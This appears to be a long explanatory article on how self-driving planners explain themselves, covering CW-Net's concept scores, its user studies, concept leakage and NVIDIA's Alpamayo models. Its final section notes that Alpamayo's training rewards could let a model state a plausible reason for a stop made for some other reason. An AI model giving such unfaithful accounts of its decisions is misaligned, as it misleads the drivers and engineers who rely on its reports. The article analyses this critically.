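| Case | Cohen's d | How often the person from the control group agrees more |
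|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicles | 0.83 | 72% |
| Traffic cone | 1.04 | 77% |
| Cyclist | 1.39 | 84% |
| All three together | 1.58 | 87% |

The combined effect is larger than any of the three it combines, probably because it is calculated from each person's average rating. One person might agree too readily about the cone and too reluctantly about the cyclist, and averaging partly cancels out these quirks. This reduces the spread of the ratings and so increases d, even though the explanations are no more persuasive. The separate figures are therefore a better guide to how much one explanation changes one judgement.

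The overall gap of 2.09 points is too large to be plausibly due to chance. If each group had 60 people, the margin of error would be about half a point. The order of the three cases is less certain, because the d for each case could be off by about 0.4 in either direction.

The explanation group's ratings also varied almost twice as much as the control group's, which suggests that the explanations convinced some people but not others. If the ratings followed a bell curve, roughly a third of the people who saw explanations still leaned towards the wrong theories.

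### A control sentence that named no other cause

The control sentence made the test easier for CW-Net to pass. In the cone video, the control group knew of one possible cause, the cone, and read a general statement about how the car had been trained, while the other group had two possible causes. People usually become less sure of a theory when they hear a rival to it, even a false one, so some of the drop in agreement could have come from hearing any second cause.

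The control sentence may have strengthened the wrong theories. Someone who reads that a car learned from people may reasonably expect it to act for human reasons, and a human driver who stops for a cyclist has usually seen the cyclist. This could have inflated the cyclist result, the largest of the three. A third group given no explanation would have shown whether the control sentence raised agreement.

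A stricter control group would have seen a false explanation in CW-Net's format, such as a high score for "intersection" at the cone. Comparing this group with people who saw the real explanation would have shown whether the real explanation's content made people doubt the driver more, or whether a false one in the same format had the same effect.

The choice of videos also favoured CW-Net. Kenny and colleagues describe the three cases as "notable situations in which the explanations proved beneficial". The study did not include the fourth situation, in which a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" accompanied a fault in the trajectory generator and could easily have misled people. Most of the classifier's flags in the 2024 validation data were false alarms, so drivers will also meet cases in which their own theory is right and the screen shows a different explanation. Because the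 study used only cases in which people's own theories were wrong, someone who believed every explanation would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show whether people would give up a correct theory as readily.

### Doubting a theory and predicting the car

A person can stop believing that the cone made the car brake and still have no idea where the car will brake next. To predict that, they need a better theory and have to apply it to a new situation.

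The cone case would have suited a prediction test well. Participants could have watched the first stop, learned that the team had removed the cone, and then said whether the car would stop again. If the driver's theory were right, the car would drive on, while CW-Net's explanation suggests that it would stop. Participants' answers could then have been checked against what the car did in the second run on the track.

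In the cyclist case, the same kind of question would have revealed almost nothing. People who believe that the planner is responding to the cyclist expect the car to stop, and so do people who know that only the backup will act, provided the backup works. Their predictions would differ only about the path the planner chooses or what would happen if the backup failed. The explanation changed people's beliefs most in this case, even though the wrong belief usually leads to the right prediction. That belief is still dangerous because it leaves a driver unprepared for the rare occasion when the backup doesn't brake.

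Belief and prediction therefore need separate tests. Prediction is not hard to measure online. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (2021) asked ten participants to mark when a simulated car would change lanes and scored them on their timing errors.

The number of correct predictions is also an imperfect measure, because some mistakes matter far more than others. Wrongly expecting a gentle stop does little harm, but a driver who wrongly expects the car to stop for a cyclist may take over too late. Two people who each predict nine out of ten events correctly could therefore differ greatly in how well they supervise the car.

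### The later studies

The studies in the *Nature* article asked participants to make predictions about the car. One involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts, according to The Rundown. The other, on situational awareness, compared CW-Net's concepts with speed and steering information. Its analysis covered the 99 participants who remained after attention checks.

The psychologist Mica Endsley proposed three levels of situational awareness that researchers often use: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) matched a different kind of explanation to each level. In the cyclist example, a driver at the first level sees someone on a bicycle. At the second, the driver understands that the planner is not responding to the cyclist, and at the third, the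 driver expects the planned path to run through the bicycle. Anyone can reach the first level by looking through the windscreen. The concept scores are most useful for the second, because people can't see from outside how the planner represents the scene.

Speed and steering are a better comparison than a fixed sentence about human demonstrations. They change from moment to moment, so both groups have a live display to follow, and they give real information about the car. For example, a falling speed often means the car is about to stop. If people predict better with concepts than with speed and steering, having a live display can't explain the difference.

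MIT AeroAstro reports that CW-Net's explanations "significantly improved" people's predictions of what the car would do, and The Rundown adds that in the 99-person study this included predictions of surprising events. The result for surprising events is the most informative. In ordinary traffic, most people can already guess that a car will keep following its lane, so an explanation can't help much.

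Neither MIT AeroAstro nor The Rundown gives an effect size for these studies, and Tomov does not discuss them. By the usual convention, "significantly" means that chance alone would produce an improvement at least as large less than 5% of the time, which does not indicate how large the improvement was.

The number of participants still gives a rough idea of the smallest effect that could have been statistically significant. If the 99 people were split into two equal groups and the analysis simply compared their averages, a significant result would need a d of at least 0.4. With a d of 0.4, a random person with concept explanations would predict better than a random person without them about 61% of the time. In an invented example, if people without the explanations got 60% of their predictions right on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a d of 0.4 would raise the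 average to 66%. The true effect might be much larger. If each person saw both kinds of display, an even smaller effect could have been significant. The 1.58 from 2024 doesn't help estimate this effect, because it measured agreement with a theory against a weaker control.

The study with experts could show whether concept scores help people who already know how such planners tend to fail, and so whether the scores add anything to general knowledge of the technology. But only nine experts took part. If they were split into two groups, the difference between the groups would have to be about d = 1.6 to be significant. Asking each expert to predict both with and without explanations would be far more sensitive, though the margin of error would still be wide. The experts also worked for the company whose planner they were judging, so their results may not apply to engineers elsewhere.

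### Predictions about a car that a person was driving

MIT AeroAstro writes that the online studies used real driving situations from Las Vegas roads. The Rundown adds that a person drove the car manually during the recordings for the situational-awareness study. That was a sensible precaution, since the planner was experimental and had no input for cyclists in the earlier tests. But it complicates the claim that people learned to predict an automated car, because the planner was not controlling the recorded car.

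CW-Net can still run while a person drives. The planner chooses a trajectory as usual, but the car does not follow it. The recording then contains both what the driver did and what the planner would have done. The published summaries do not specify which of these the participants had to predict.

If participants predicted how the car in the video would move, they were predicting a human driver, and the concept scores had no effect on what the car did. The scores could still help, because the planner learned from human driving and a score might draw attention to a stopped vehicle that a viewer had missed. The result would show that concept scores help people follow a traffic scene, but it would be little evidence that they help people anticipate a planner's mistakes, since a human driver doesn't brake for a stopped vehicle that the planner has hallucinated.

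If viewers instead predicted the planner's choice, the study was closer to its stated subject. It would then resemble the open-loop simulations in nuPlan, in which a planner proposes paths but the car follows a human driver's path, so the planner's choices do not affect the next scene. A planner that stops for no reason and then fails to set off again would make repeated odd proposals while the recorded car drove on normally. Viewers would never have to make predictions in a situation that the planner's own errors had created.

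The two tasks differ most when the planner's decision differs from the driver's. For example, if the planner would stop on an empty road but the person at the wheel drives on, a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle" would help someone predict the planner's decision but mislead someone predicting what the car does in the video.

If participants were predicting what the planner would do, the concepts may also have helped by revealing its plan. On the test car's screen, the scores described the path the planner had chosen, which extends into the future. If the online display worked the same way and included "stopped" or "left", a high score for either would have nearly given away the answer, whereas speed and steering describe only what the car is doing now. People could then have done better with the concepts without understanding any of the reasons for the plan.

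Advance notice of the car's plan is useful to a driver whether or not it improves understanding, but a line on the map can provide it too. To measure what the concepts add, researchers could show both groups the planned path and give only one group the concept scores. They could also leave out the scores that describe the car's own motion and keep those about other road users.

### At a screen and at the wheel

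With videos, every participant sees the same events, and nobody gets hurt if a participant misjudges the car. Ninety-nine people could not have taken turns in a test car on the Las Vegas Strip under comparable conditions. Video is a reasonable substitute for the road when testing whether people can understand a concept score and draw a sensible conclusion from it.

Watching clips online is an imperfect substitute for supervising a car. Someone who agrees to watch a short clip expects something to happen and probably pays attention throughout, whereas a safety driver may go for hours without an incident, and their attention tends to drift. Reading the percentages in a real car also competes with watching the traffic. Participants at home don't face that distraction, so their prediction scores don't reflect it.

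The driver also has information that a video lacks. They can feel the car begin to brake, turn to look at a cyclist who has left the camera's view, and remember how the car behaved at the last junction. Having these other clues could make the explanations less valuable on the road than online, or more valuable if the driver uses the scores to interpret those clues.

The driver can also experiment. With the parked vehicles, the driver learned a good deal by moving the car and watching what it did next. Online participants can only judge the evidence the researchers show them. When they accept an explanation, they may be trusting the display or giving the answer they think the researchers want.

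### Takeover times, crashes and long-term use

None of the studies measured whether people took over from the car sooner or at better moments, and a better understanding of the car doesn't guarantee either. AAA's *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) describes research in which drivers' scores for understanding their driver-assistance systems did not predict how they handled unusual situations in a simulator, although this may be because the sample was small.

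Even the road cases do not show whether explanations help drivers react quickly. In the cyclist tests, the driver became aware of the low score over several runs and began later runs at lower speeds. The explanation changed a decision the driver made before the next approach, so the driver did not have to read the screen and take control within seconds.

A takeover leaves a driver less time than a slower start does. At 36 km/h, a car travels 10 metres every second before it brakes, then another 10 metres while stopping. A driver who takes one second to read the screen and another to move a foot to the brake has to start reading 30 metres before the cyclist. The Rundown reports, from the CW-Net project page, that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. If reading and interpreting them takes two seconds instead of one, the distance grows to 40 metres. A correct explanation that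 improves people's predictions in an online study can therefore still come too late for a driver to act on.

Researchers could test this with the same kind of video by asking people to press a key when they would take over. They could then compare how early each group pressed the key before real mistakes and how often each group pressed it when nothing was wrong. They would need the second measure because a nervous person who takes over all the time would never be late.

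The studies could not measure crashes either, because the online participants were not in a car and crashes are too rare for a few days on a test track to reveal a difference. Better predictions might reduce crashes, but only if drivers notice the explanation, interpret it in time and respond safely. A display that distracted drivers could cancel out the benefit.

Long-term use could change the result in either direction. With practice, drivers might learn how high each score has to be before the car acts on it, or they might see so many false alarms that they stop looking at the screen. Jansen, Colley and colleagues, in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, had 50 people watch driving videos twice a day for three days, but a safety driver would form habits over months.

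## Built-in concepts compared with explanations added afterwards

CW-Net has two versions, which differ in whether the numbers on the display affect the car. They would look the same from the driver's seat, so a driver could learn to read the display without knowing which version the car uses.

In the main version, the planner ranks its candidate paths by the concept scores alone. In the parallel version, which ran beside the parked vehicles, the original planner ranks the paths and the scores are only for display. This makes the scores a post-hoc explanation, one that accompanies or follows a decision but plays no part in making it.

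### What each version gains and gives up

The main version lets an engineer test an explanation by changing a score and seeing whether the planner's choice changes. Tomov describes the benefit for drivers: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it."

The drawback of built-in concepts is that a different planner now drives the car. Tomov acknowledges that adding explanations naively can make an AI system slower and less capable, which is why the comparison in simulation mattered. CW-Net also chose a different path from the original planner in 5 to 6% of cases, so a company that had already tested the original would have to test the replacement too. The car may also drive badly in situations that the concepts don't describe well.

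The parallel version avoids these drawbacks because it leaves the original planner unchanged. A faulty concept classifier can still mislead the driver, but it cannot change the planner's decisions, and engineers can add a concept to the screen without retesting the driving software. However, the percentages may be unrelated to the decision.

### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would reject the parallel version as a basis for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models they can understand from the start instead of building a second model to explain the first. An explanation that copied the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90%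 of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

CW-Net made the same choice as the original planner in 94 to 95% of cases. When CW-Net itself drives, the other 5 to 6% are not errors in the explanation, because the concept scores come from the planner that made the choice. But Kenny and colleagues trained CW-Net to copy the original planner so that they could explain that planner. Rudin's objection applies in full to this use, because in about one case in 18 CW-Net would explain a choice that the original planner did not make.

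Even if an explanation model always agreed with the original, it could misdescribe how the original works, since two models can reach the same answers from different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a model that approximated COMPAS partly from race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. The safety driver's guess about the pickup zone had the same weakness. If vehicles usually park beside such zones, a model that attributes the stops to the zones will predict most of them correctly, even if the planner responds only to the vehicles.

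Many engineers accept black boxes because they expect a readable model to perform worse. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data that consist of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

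A planner is a better candidate for Rudin's approach than a program that works from camera images, because perception has already converted the images into a list of objects with positions and speeds. CW-Net follows this approach only in part, since it makes the last step readable but keeps the original encoders, which are still black boxes. DriveIRL's 2022 network, which added up six weighted scores, was closer to what Rudin recommends, although its scores would have meant little to a driver.

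### The case for explaining afterwards

Rudin's point about agreement applies to explanations that come from an imitation of the black box. Other post-hoc methods test the black box itself. A counterfactual explanation, for example, shows a small change to the input that would change the model's decision. It might show that the car would have stopped if the van ahead had been two metres closer. The original model makes both decisions, so the explanation doesn't rely on an imitation that could be wrong.

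*OCTET* (2023) presents a way to produce such explanations for street scenes. An image generator represents each scene as a set of movable "blobs", most of which correspond to objects or parts of the road. The method then searches for small changes in the blobs' positions or appearance that reverse a classifier's decision. A user can restrict the search to one object. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on, but the classifier did not answer "stop". The search found that the classifier would have answered "stop" if that car had been closer and its brake lights clearer. Lit brake lights on another vehicle would also have changed the answer to "stop", which the researchers had not expected.

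They then tested whether counterfactuals help people understand a faulty model. They trained a classifier to judge from an image whether a car could turn right, and deliberately made it flawed, so that a car on the left of the road could affect its answer. Forty people took part, in two groups of 20. Everyone saw a series of images with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each. Both groups then predicted the classifier's answers for new images, without counterfactuals, and described in their own words what they had understood about it.

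| Measure | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions for new images | 70% | 52.5% |
| Participants who mentioned the planted flaw | 65% | 0% |

Thirteen of the 20 people who saw counterfactuals found the flaw, and nobody in the other group did. Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference, but the groups were small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 40 to 85% with counterfactuals and up to about 17% without. The scoring was also crude, since it counted everyone who used the word "left" in their answer as having found the flaw, whatever they meant by it.

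OCTET's prediction test is stricter in one way than Kenny and colleagues' 2024 online study. OCTET's participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases without seeing an explanation, whereas the CW-Net participants rated a theory about a video they had just seen. But OCTET's classifier only labels still images and does not choose a path or control a car, and the participants studied its decisions at leisure.

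The planted flaw also shows why engineers might want a post-hoc method even for a planner with built-in concepts. None of CW-Net's concepts distinguishes a vehicle on the left from one on the right. If its planner had the same flaw, the "close" score might rise before an odd decision, but nothing on the screen would show that the side mattered. Kenny and colleagues had to choose the concepts in advance, so the scores can reflect only the causes they thought of, while a counterfactual search can find a cause that nobody has named.

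Other research is less encouraging about both approaches. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked 240 people to work out which features of artificial images influenced a classifier. Some participants just compared various images and the classifier's predictions for them. They did better than those given concept-based explanations and about as well as those given counterfactuals, although counterfactuals helped people identify some features more accurately.

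The team in the CW-Net car used much the same method when they moved the car away from the parked vehicles and removed the traffic cone. Those changes gave better evidence about the car than the percentages alone. A useful comparison group for a future CW-Net study would therefore be people who see no concept scores but watch the car in several variations of the same scene.

### Concept bottleneck models

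CW-Net's main version belongs to a family of networks that first predict a set of named concepts and then use only those predictions to reach a decision. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave these networks their usual name and described a simple way to build them. An engineer resizes one layer of an ordinary neural network to have one number per concept, and adds a training loss that pulls each number towards the label for its concept.

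One of their models graded arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A radiologist who saw that the model had mistaken a blemish for a bone spur could correct that one value, and the model would recalculate the grade. Another model identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

The researchers compared three ways to train such a model:

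- **Independent:** the decision layer learns from the true concept labels, and the concept layer learns separately.
- **Sequential:** the concept layer learns first, and the decision layer then learns from its predictions, including its mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn together, so the concept layer can adjust its predictions to help the decision layer.

On X-rays, all three models did at least as well as an ordinary network. On bird photographs, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the joint model 19.9%, and the other two about 24%. Letting the concepts adapt to the task recovered most of the lost accuracy. CW-Net is most like the joint model, since it has one loss for the labels and another for copying the planner's choices.

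However, Koh and colleagues trained the layers that lead up to the concepts, so the network could learn to recognise bone spurs or wing colours. Kenny and colleagues froze the planner's encoders, so CW-Net's classifier had to identify its concepts from numbers that the planner had learned for another purpose. In this sense, even the main version of CW-Net is partly an explanation added afterwards.

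Koh and colleagues also tried reading concepts out of an ordinary network that had not learned them. A linear classifier got 9.3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. CW-Net's classifier may be more powerful than a linear one, but the result suggests another reason why it recognizes concepts poorly, which is that nothing in the original planner's training encouraged the planner to keep them separate. Engineers may still prefer to add concepts to a finished network because they don't have to train a new one. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* describes a technique that can convert any computer vision model into one that explains its predictions through concepts.

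### Concept leakage

A concept score can be accurate and still carry information unrelated to its name, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. A network had to decide whether each digit was odd or even using only two concept scores, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Two constant answers contain no information about whether a digit is odd, so the network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

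Digits with the same label still got different scores. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 might score 3%, and one that looks nothing like a 4 might score 0.1%. Both scores mean "no", but the difference between them helped the next layer identify the digit. This happened even though the researchers had trained the concept layer before the network had an odd-or-even task to learn.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the network had named concepts for only two. On a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect performance earns 1, a network that used the true labels for those two concepts reached 0.875, while one that used concept scores reached 0.999. During joint training, the two scores had come to include information about the third fact. Mahinpei and colleagues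 also report that leakage in these experiments distorted how important the concepts seemed to be, which is a problem for anyone who reads the scores as reasons.

The usual definition compares how much a score and a true label reveal about the final decision. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes that a concept's score leaks information about the task when

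I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true yes-or-no label, Ĉ is the model's version of the concept, and Y is the correct final answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For CW-Net, Y would be the path that the original planner prefers.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it usually helps a model's performance, and the concept scores can still look accurate.

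A low leakage score isn't always a good sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the task, and a version that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, came from a model that makes its decision from the image rather than from its concepts.

The two versions of CW-Net involve a similar trade-off. In the main version, the scores determine the car's decision, but training also shapes them to include any information that helps copy the original planner. In the parallel version, engineers could train the classifier on the labels alone, which should make the scores better match the concepts they are named after, but the scores would have no effect on the car.

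### Whether the names could carry the planner's choices

CW-Net agreed with the original planner on 94 to 95% of held-out cases, which the preprint calls "ranker accuracy". If this is the share of scenes in which both planners rank the same path first, it is remarkably high, because a random choice among the 146 candidates would match less than 1% of the time. The concepts' names alone probably could not carry enough information for such close agreement. This is an inference, explained below, and not a finding of Kenny and colleagues.

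Suppose the eight concepts gave perfect yes-or-no answers under the 2022 definitions. A path can go straight, turn left, turn right or do none of these (four possibilities), and it can be stopped, slow or neither (three). "Intersection", "close" and "approaching stopped vehicle" can each be true or false. That allows at most 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Each scene has 146 candidate paths, so some of them must share the same answers, and the reward layer would have to give those paths the same reward.

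Real scenes would allow far fewer combinations. On a clear, straight road, every path that continues at more than 9.5 km/h has the same eight answers, "yes" for "straight" and "no" for everything else. If 50 candidates fit that description and the original planner picks one of them, a reward layer given only the answers could do no better than choose among them at random, which would match the original planner 2% of the time.

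The ten-concept set allows more combinations in theory, up to 1,024. But many of its concepts, including "traffic light", "stop sign" and "pick-up and drop-off zone", describe surroundings that are the same for every candidate path, so they will often do little to distinguish one path from another.

So the scores probably contain more information than whether a concept applies. Some of this extra information may be harmless. If the score for "slow" falls smoothly from 99% at walking pace to 5% at 20 km/h, the reward layer receives a rough measure of each path's speed. This counts as leakage under the strict definition, but few drivers would feel misled by it. The planner might be able to rank the 50 paths on the clear road from such differences in score alone. A "slow" score that also depends on the width of the lane could be much more misleading.

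Several things could weaken the argument. The held-out data may include many easy scenes, such as a car waiting in a queue, where "stopped" alone is enough to identify the right path. The 2022 definitions may differ from the ones behind CW-Net's labels. And if "ranker accuracy" measures how often pairs of paths are put in the right order, instead of how often the first choice is right, guessing would score 50%, and reaching 94% would require much less information.

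On the other hand, the classifier's many false alarms suggest leakage. If the reward layer used the scores only as their names imply, it would constantly react to vehicles that weren't there, yet CW-Net copied the original planner almost perfectly. This is possible if the reward layer learned to use patterns in the scores that have little to do with the names. That explanation is also consistent with Rountree and colleagues' finding that, in two simpler tasks, the concepts that applied had no special influence.

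The form in which the reward layer receives the scores affects how much of this a driver could see. Classifiers usually compute a raw score, or logit, and then convert it into a probability. Koh and colleagues passed the raw scores to the decision layer in their sequential and joint models. CW-Net's formula would fit either form. If its reward layer receives raw scores, large differences between them can disappear on the screen. Raw scores of −5 and −8 become 0.7% and 0.03%, and a driver would probably treat both as zero. But the reward layer would receive scores 3 points apart, about the same gap as between 50% and 95%.

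### How to measure leakage in CW-Net

Engineers with access to the labelled data could replace this inference with a measurement. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy that a model gains beyond the best possible result from the true concepts:

Λ = max(ACC_model − ACC_optimal, 0)

To measure leakage in CW-Net, the engineers would train a second reward layer on the true labels and count how often it chose the same path as the original planner. If the paths matched 40% of the time (an invented figure), leakage would account for roughly 54 percentage points of CW-Net's 94% agreement with that planner. This would be an estimate, because the second reward layer might not be the best possible one.

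They could also test one concept at a time, as in the experiment with the missing 4s and 5s. In scenes with no intersection nearby, the correct answer for "intersection" is "no" for all 146 candidates. A reward layer that receives only the "intersection" score should therefore choose the original planner's path less than 1% of the time. If it chose that path much more often, the score would have to contain information about something other than intersections.

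The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before the reward layer uses it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way of imposing a real bottleneck. Rounding would remove the difference between 3% and 0.1%, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no concepts can carry more information than expected when there are enough of them. For a planner with eight concepts, the greater problem would be too little information, because the car could no longer tell apart most of the paths on a clear road.

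### Why some leakage may be worth keeping

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that engineers should aim for "benign" leakage rather than try to remove all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses nothing else will miss part of what it needs. With benign leakage, the model keeps the extra information separate from the part that represents each concept, so a person can still correct a concept and get a sensible response.

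In one experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga trained models to identify birds from only 22 concepts. A model designed to avoid leakage was right 47.6% of the time. Another model had 500 unlabelled numbers alongside its concept scores, and an extra training loss penalised it for wrong answers when it was given the true concept values. It was right 73.3% of the time, and the two models recognised the concepts almost equally well.

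The second model also seemed to use its concepts much as the leak-free model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the most weight in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 inputs on average, about as many as two separately trained copies of the leak-free model. Without the extra loss, the overlap fell to 2.0. Unlabelled information therefore did less harm than not training the model to use the concepts properly.

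This defence has some force for a self-driving car. CW-Net's eight concepts leave out lane width, the curve of the road, pedestrians and much else. A version without leakage might be easier to understand but drive much worse, which would not make anyone safer. Tomov presents the difference of less than 1% in most simulation results as explainability "without sacrificing performance", but keeping the difference that small may depend on leakage.

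But Espinosa Zarlenga measured the models and did not test what people understood. The extra information in the bird model was also in separate numbers, where an engineer could find it. In CW-Net, the reward layer's only input is the concept scores, so any extra information has to be in those scores, and a driver who sees "slow" at 64% cannot tell how much of that figure reflects speed.

Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, which are patterns that hold in the training data by coincidence and fail elsewhere, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks. Shortcuts are a central concern for a car that stops for a nonexistent vehicle. One compromise would be to give CW-Net a few openly unlabelled inputs and show on the screen how much they contributed to each decision. The driver would then at least know when the named concepts were only a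 small part of the reason.

### What "causally faithful" guarantees

The main version of CW-Net guarantees that two candidate paths with the same concept scores get the same reward. If something in the scene changes but no path's scores change, the planner's ranking stays the same. No post-hoc explanation can guarantee this. The guarantee does not depend on how well the classifier recognises concepts or on whether the scores leak.

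As the traffic cone case showed, the guarantee covers the planner's calculations, not conditions on the road. Koh and colleagues make the same distinction for concept bottleneck models. If a model uses swelling to grade arthritis, changing its swelling score may change the grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

The guarantee also doesn't cover stops by Lab2Car or an emergency brake. Tomov's statement that a concept triggers the car's braking was therefore wrong in the cyclist case, which he describes in the same article. It is also too simple for the main version, where the highest-scoring concept may not have the most influence.

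The screen also leaves out most of the calculation. The planner chooses by comparing paths, but the driver sees only the chosen path's scores. Suppose the car stops, and the driver sees a "close" score of 60% for the stopping path but not the score for the best path that drives on. If that hidden score was 95%, the planner may have stopped to keep its distance from another vehicle. If it was 20%, the planner rejected the path that stayed farther away, so something else probably counted against that path.

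The software could show the scores for the best rejected path next to those for the chosen one. This would help an engineer reviewing a recording, but a driver would have to read 16 or 20 percentages instead of eight or ten. Rudin notes that people can handle at most seven things at once, give or take two, and the current display is already near or above that limit.

Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that CW-Net cannot explain why it assigns a concept to a scene, because its encoders and classifier are still black boxes. To find out what raised a score, as in the traffic cone case, an engineer would need a post-hoc method. The engineer could delete items from the scene one at a time, or use a search like OCTET's to look for the smallest change to the scene that lowers the concept score.

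## Driving systems that explain themselves in sentences

CW-Net's concept scores can reflect only the situations its engineers listed in advance. Vision-language-action models, which have no such list, take in camera images and text and produce both a path for the car and a written reason for it. One such reason, from NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), is "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones."

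In 2018, Kim and colleagues trained a network to describe a driving model's actions and the reasons for them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes their dataset, BDD-X, as a small set of human-written explanations of drivers' behaviour. Newer systems such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo generate the reason before the path, so the reason can affect the driving.

### From camera images to a sentence and a path

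*Alpamayo-R1* describes a model that works in four steps:

1. A vision encoder turns each camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. An image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens.
2. A language model called Cosmos-Reason takes in these tokens, the car's recent motion and any text, such as a route instruction.
3. The language model generates its reasoning one token at a time. Its standing instructions ask for the reasoning first and then the path, as *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports.
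4. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the path as 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds.

The action expert does not pick from a list of candidates, as the planner in the CW-Net study does. It starts with random values for the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path, and corrects them in a series of small steps:

aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ × v(aₜ, o, Reason)

Here a is the set of accelerations and curvatures, v is the correction the network computes, and δ is the step size. With δ at 0.1, the action expert takes ten steps. The other two inputs are o, which is the images and the car's recent motion, and Reason, which is the text.

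Both o and Reason feed into v, so information about the scene can reach the path without going through the text. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that every layer of the action expert can use the language model's stored numbers for the whole sequence, including the images. Training could therefore produce an action expert that uses the images but not the text. In CW-Net's main version, the reward layer can't bypass the concept scores in this way, because they are its only input.

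Generating the text also takes time. In NVIDIA's 2025 tests on a high-end graphics card, the model took 99 milliseconds to produce a path, including 70 milliseconds to generate 40 tokens of reasoning.

Later models in the family keep the same general design. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo 2 Super combines a language model of 32 billion parameters (adjustable settings) with an action expert of 2 billion, and takes images from up to seven cameras. It is too large to run in a car. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* describes it as a teacher from which developers derive smaller models.

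Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters, is small enough to run in a car. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it turns images into a path in 160 to 190 milliseconds on an in-car computer. It generates reasoning only when needed, so it may not produce a sentence on a routine stretch of road.

### How NVIDIA trained the reasoning

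Explanations in earlier driving datasets were often too vague to learn from. In many, the labelers advised caution without naming an action, or gave sunny weather as a reason. In others, they named a cause that appeared only after the driver had acted, because they had watched the whole video.

Each of NVIDIA's labels, called a Chain of Causation, links one driving decision to its causes. Annotators choose the decision from a fixed list of 15, which includes yielding, changing lane and following the vehicle ahead, but they can name any cause. They list the possible causes after watching only the first two seconds of a clip, then watch the next six to identify the decision. If a car brakes for a red light and a pedestrian steps out three seconds later, annotators cannot list the pedestrian as a cause of the braking.

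The dataset has 700,000 video segments. Large models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the labels, since people could check only a small share.

Training then had three stages. The model first learned to produce paths, and then learned to imitate the labelled reasons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it generated several answers for each scene, and training favoured those that earned the highest reward. The reward had three parts:

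- **Reasoning quality:** another AI model compares the text with the reference explanation and grades it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency:** a set of rules extracts the intended manoeuvre from the text and compares it with the path. The model earns 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise.
- **Path quality:** the model loses points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

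### What NVIDIA's consistency score measures

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of Alpamayo-R1 with half a billion parameters. In the table, a "close encounter" means the car came too near another road user.

| Training | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With the reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
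| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the explanations but made them match the driving less closely. After training by imitation alone, the model could generate text saying the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, along with a path on which the car stopped halfway and never started again. The consistency reward largely fixed such mismatches.

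The rules check the stated manoeuvre but not the stated cause, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of the explanations were true. If the car stops, "stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" both earn the point. The reasoning grade covers causes, but it compares them with a reference explanation of the scene, not with what produced the model's path. A model could therefore score well on both measures by giving a sensible reason for a stop that it made for some other reason.

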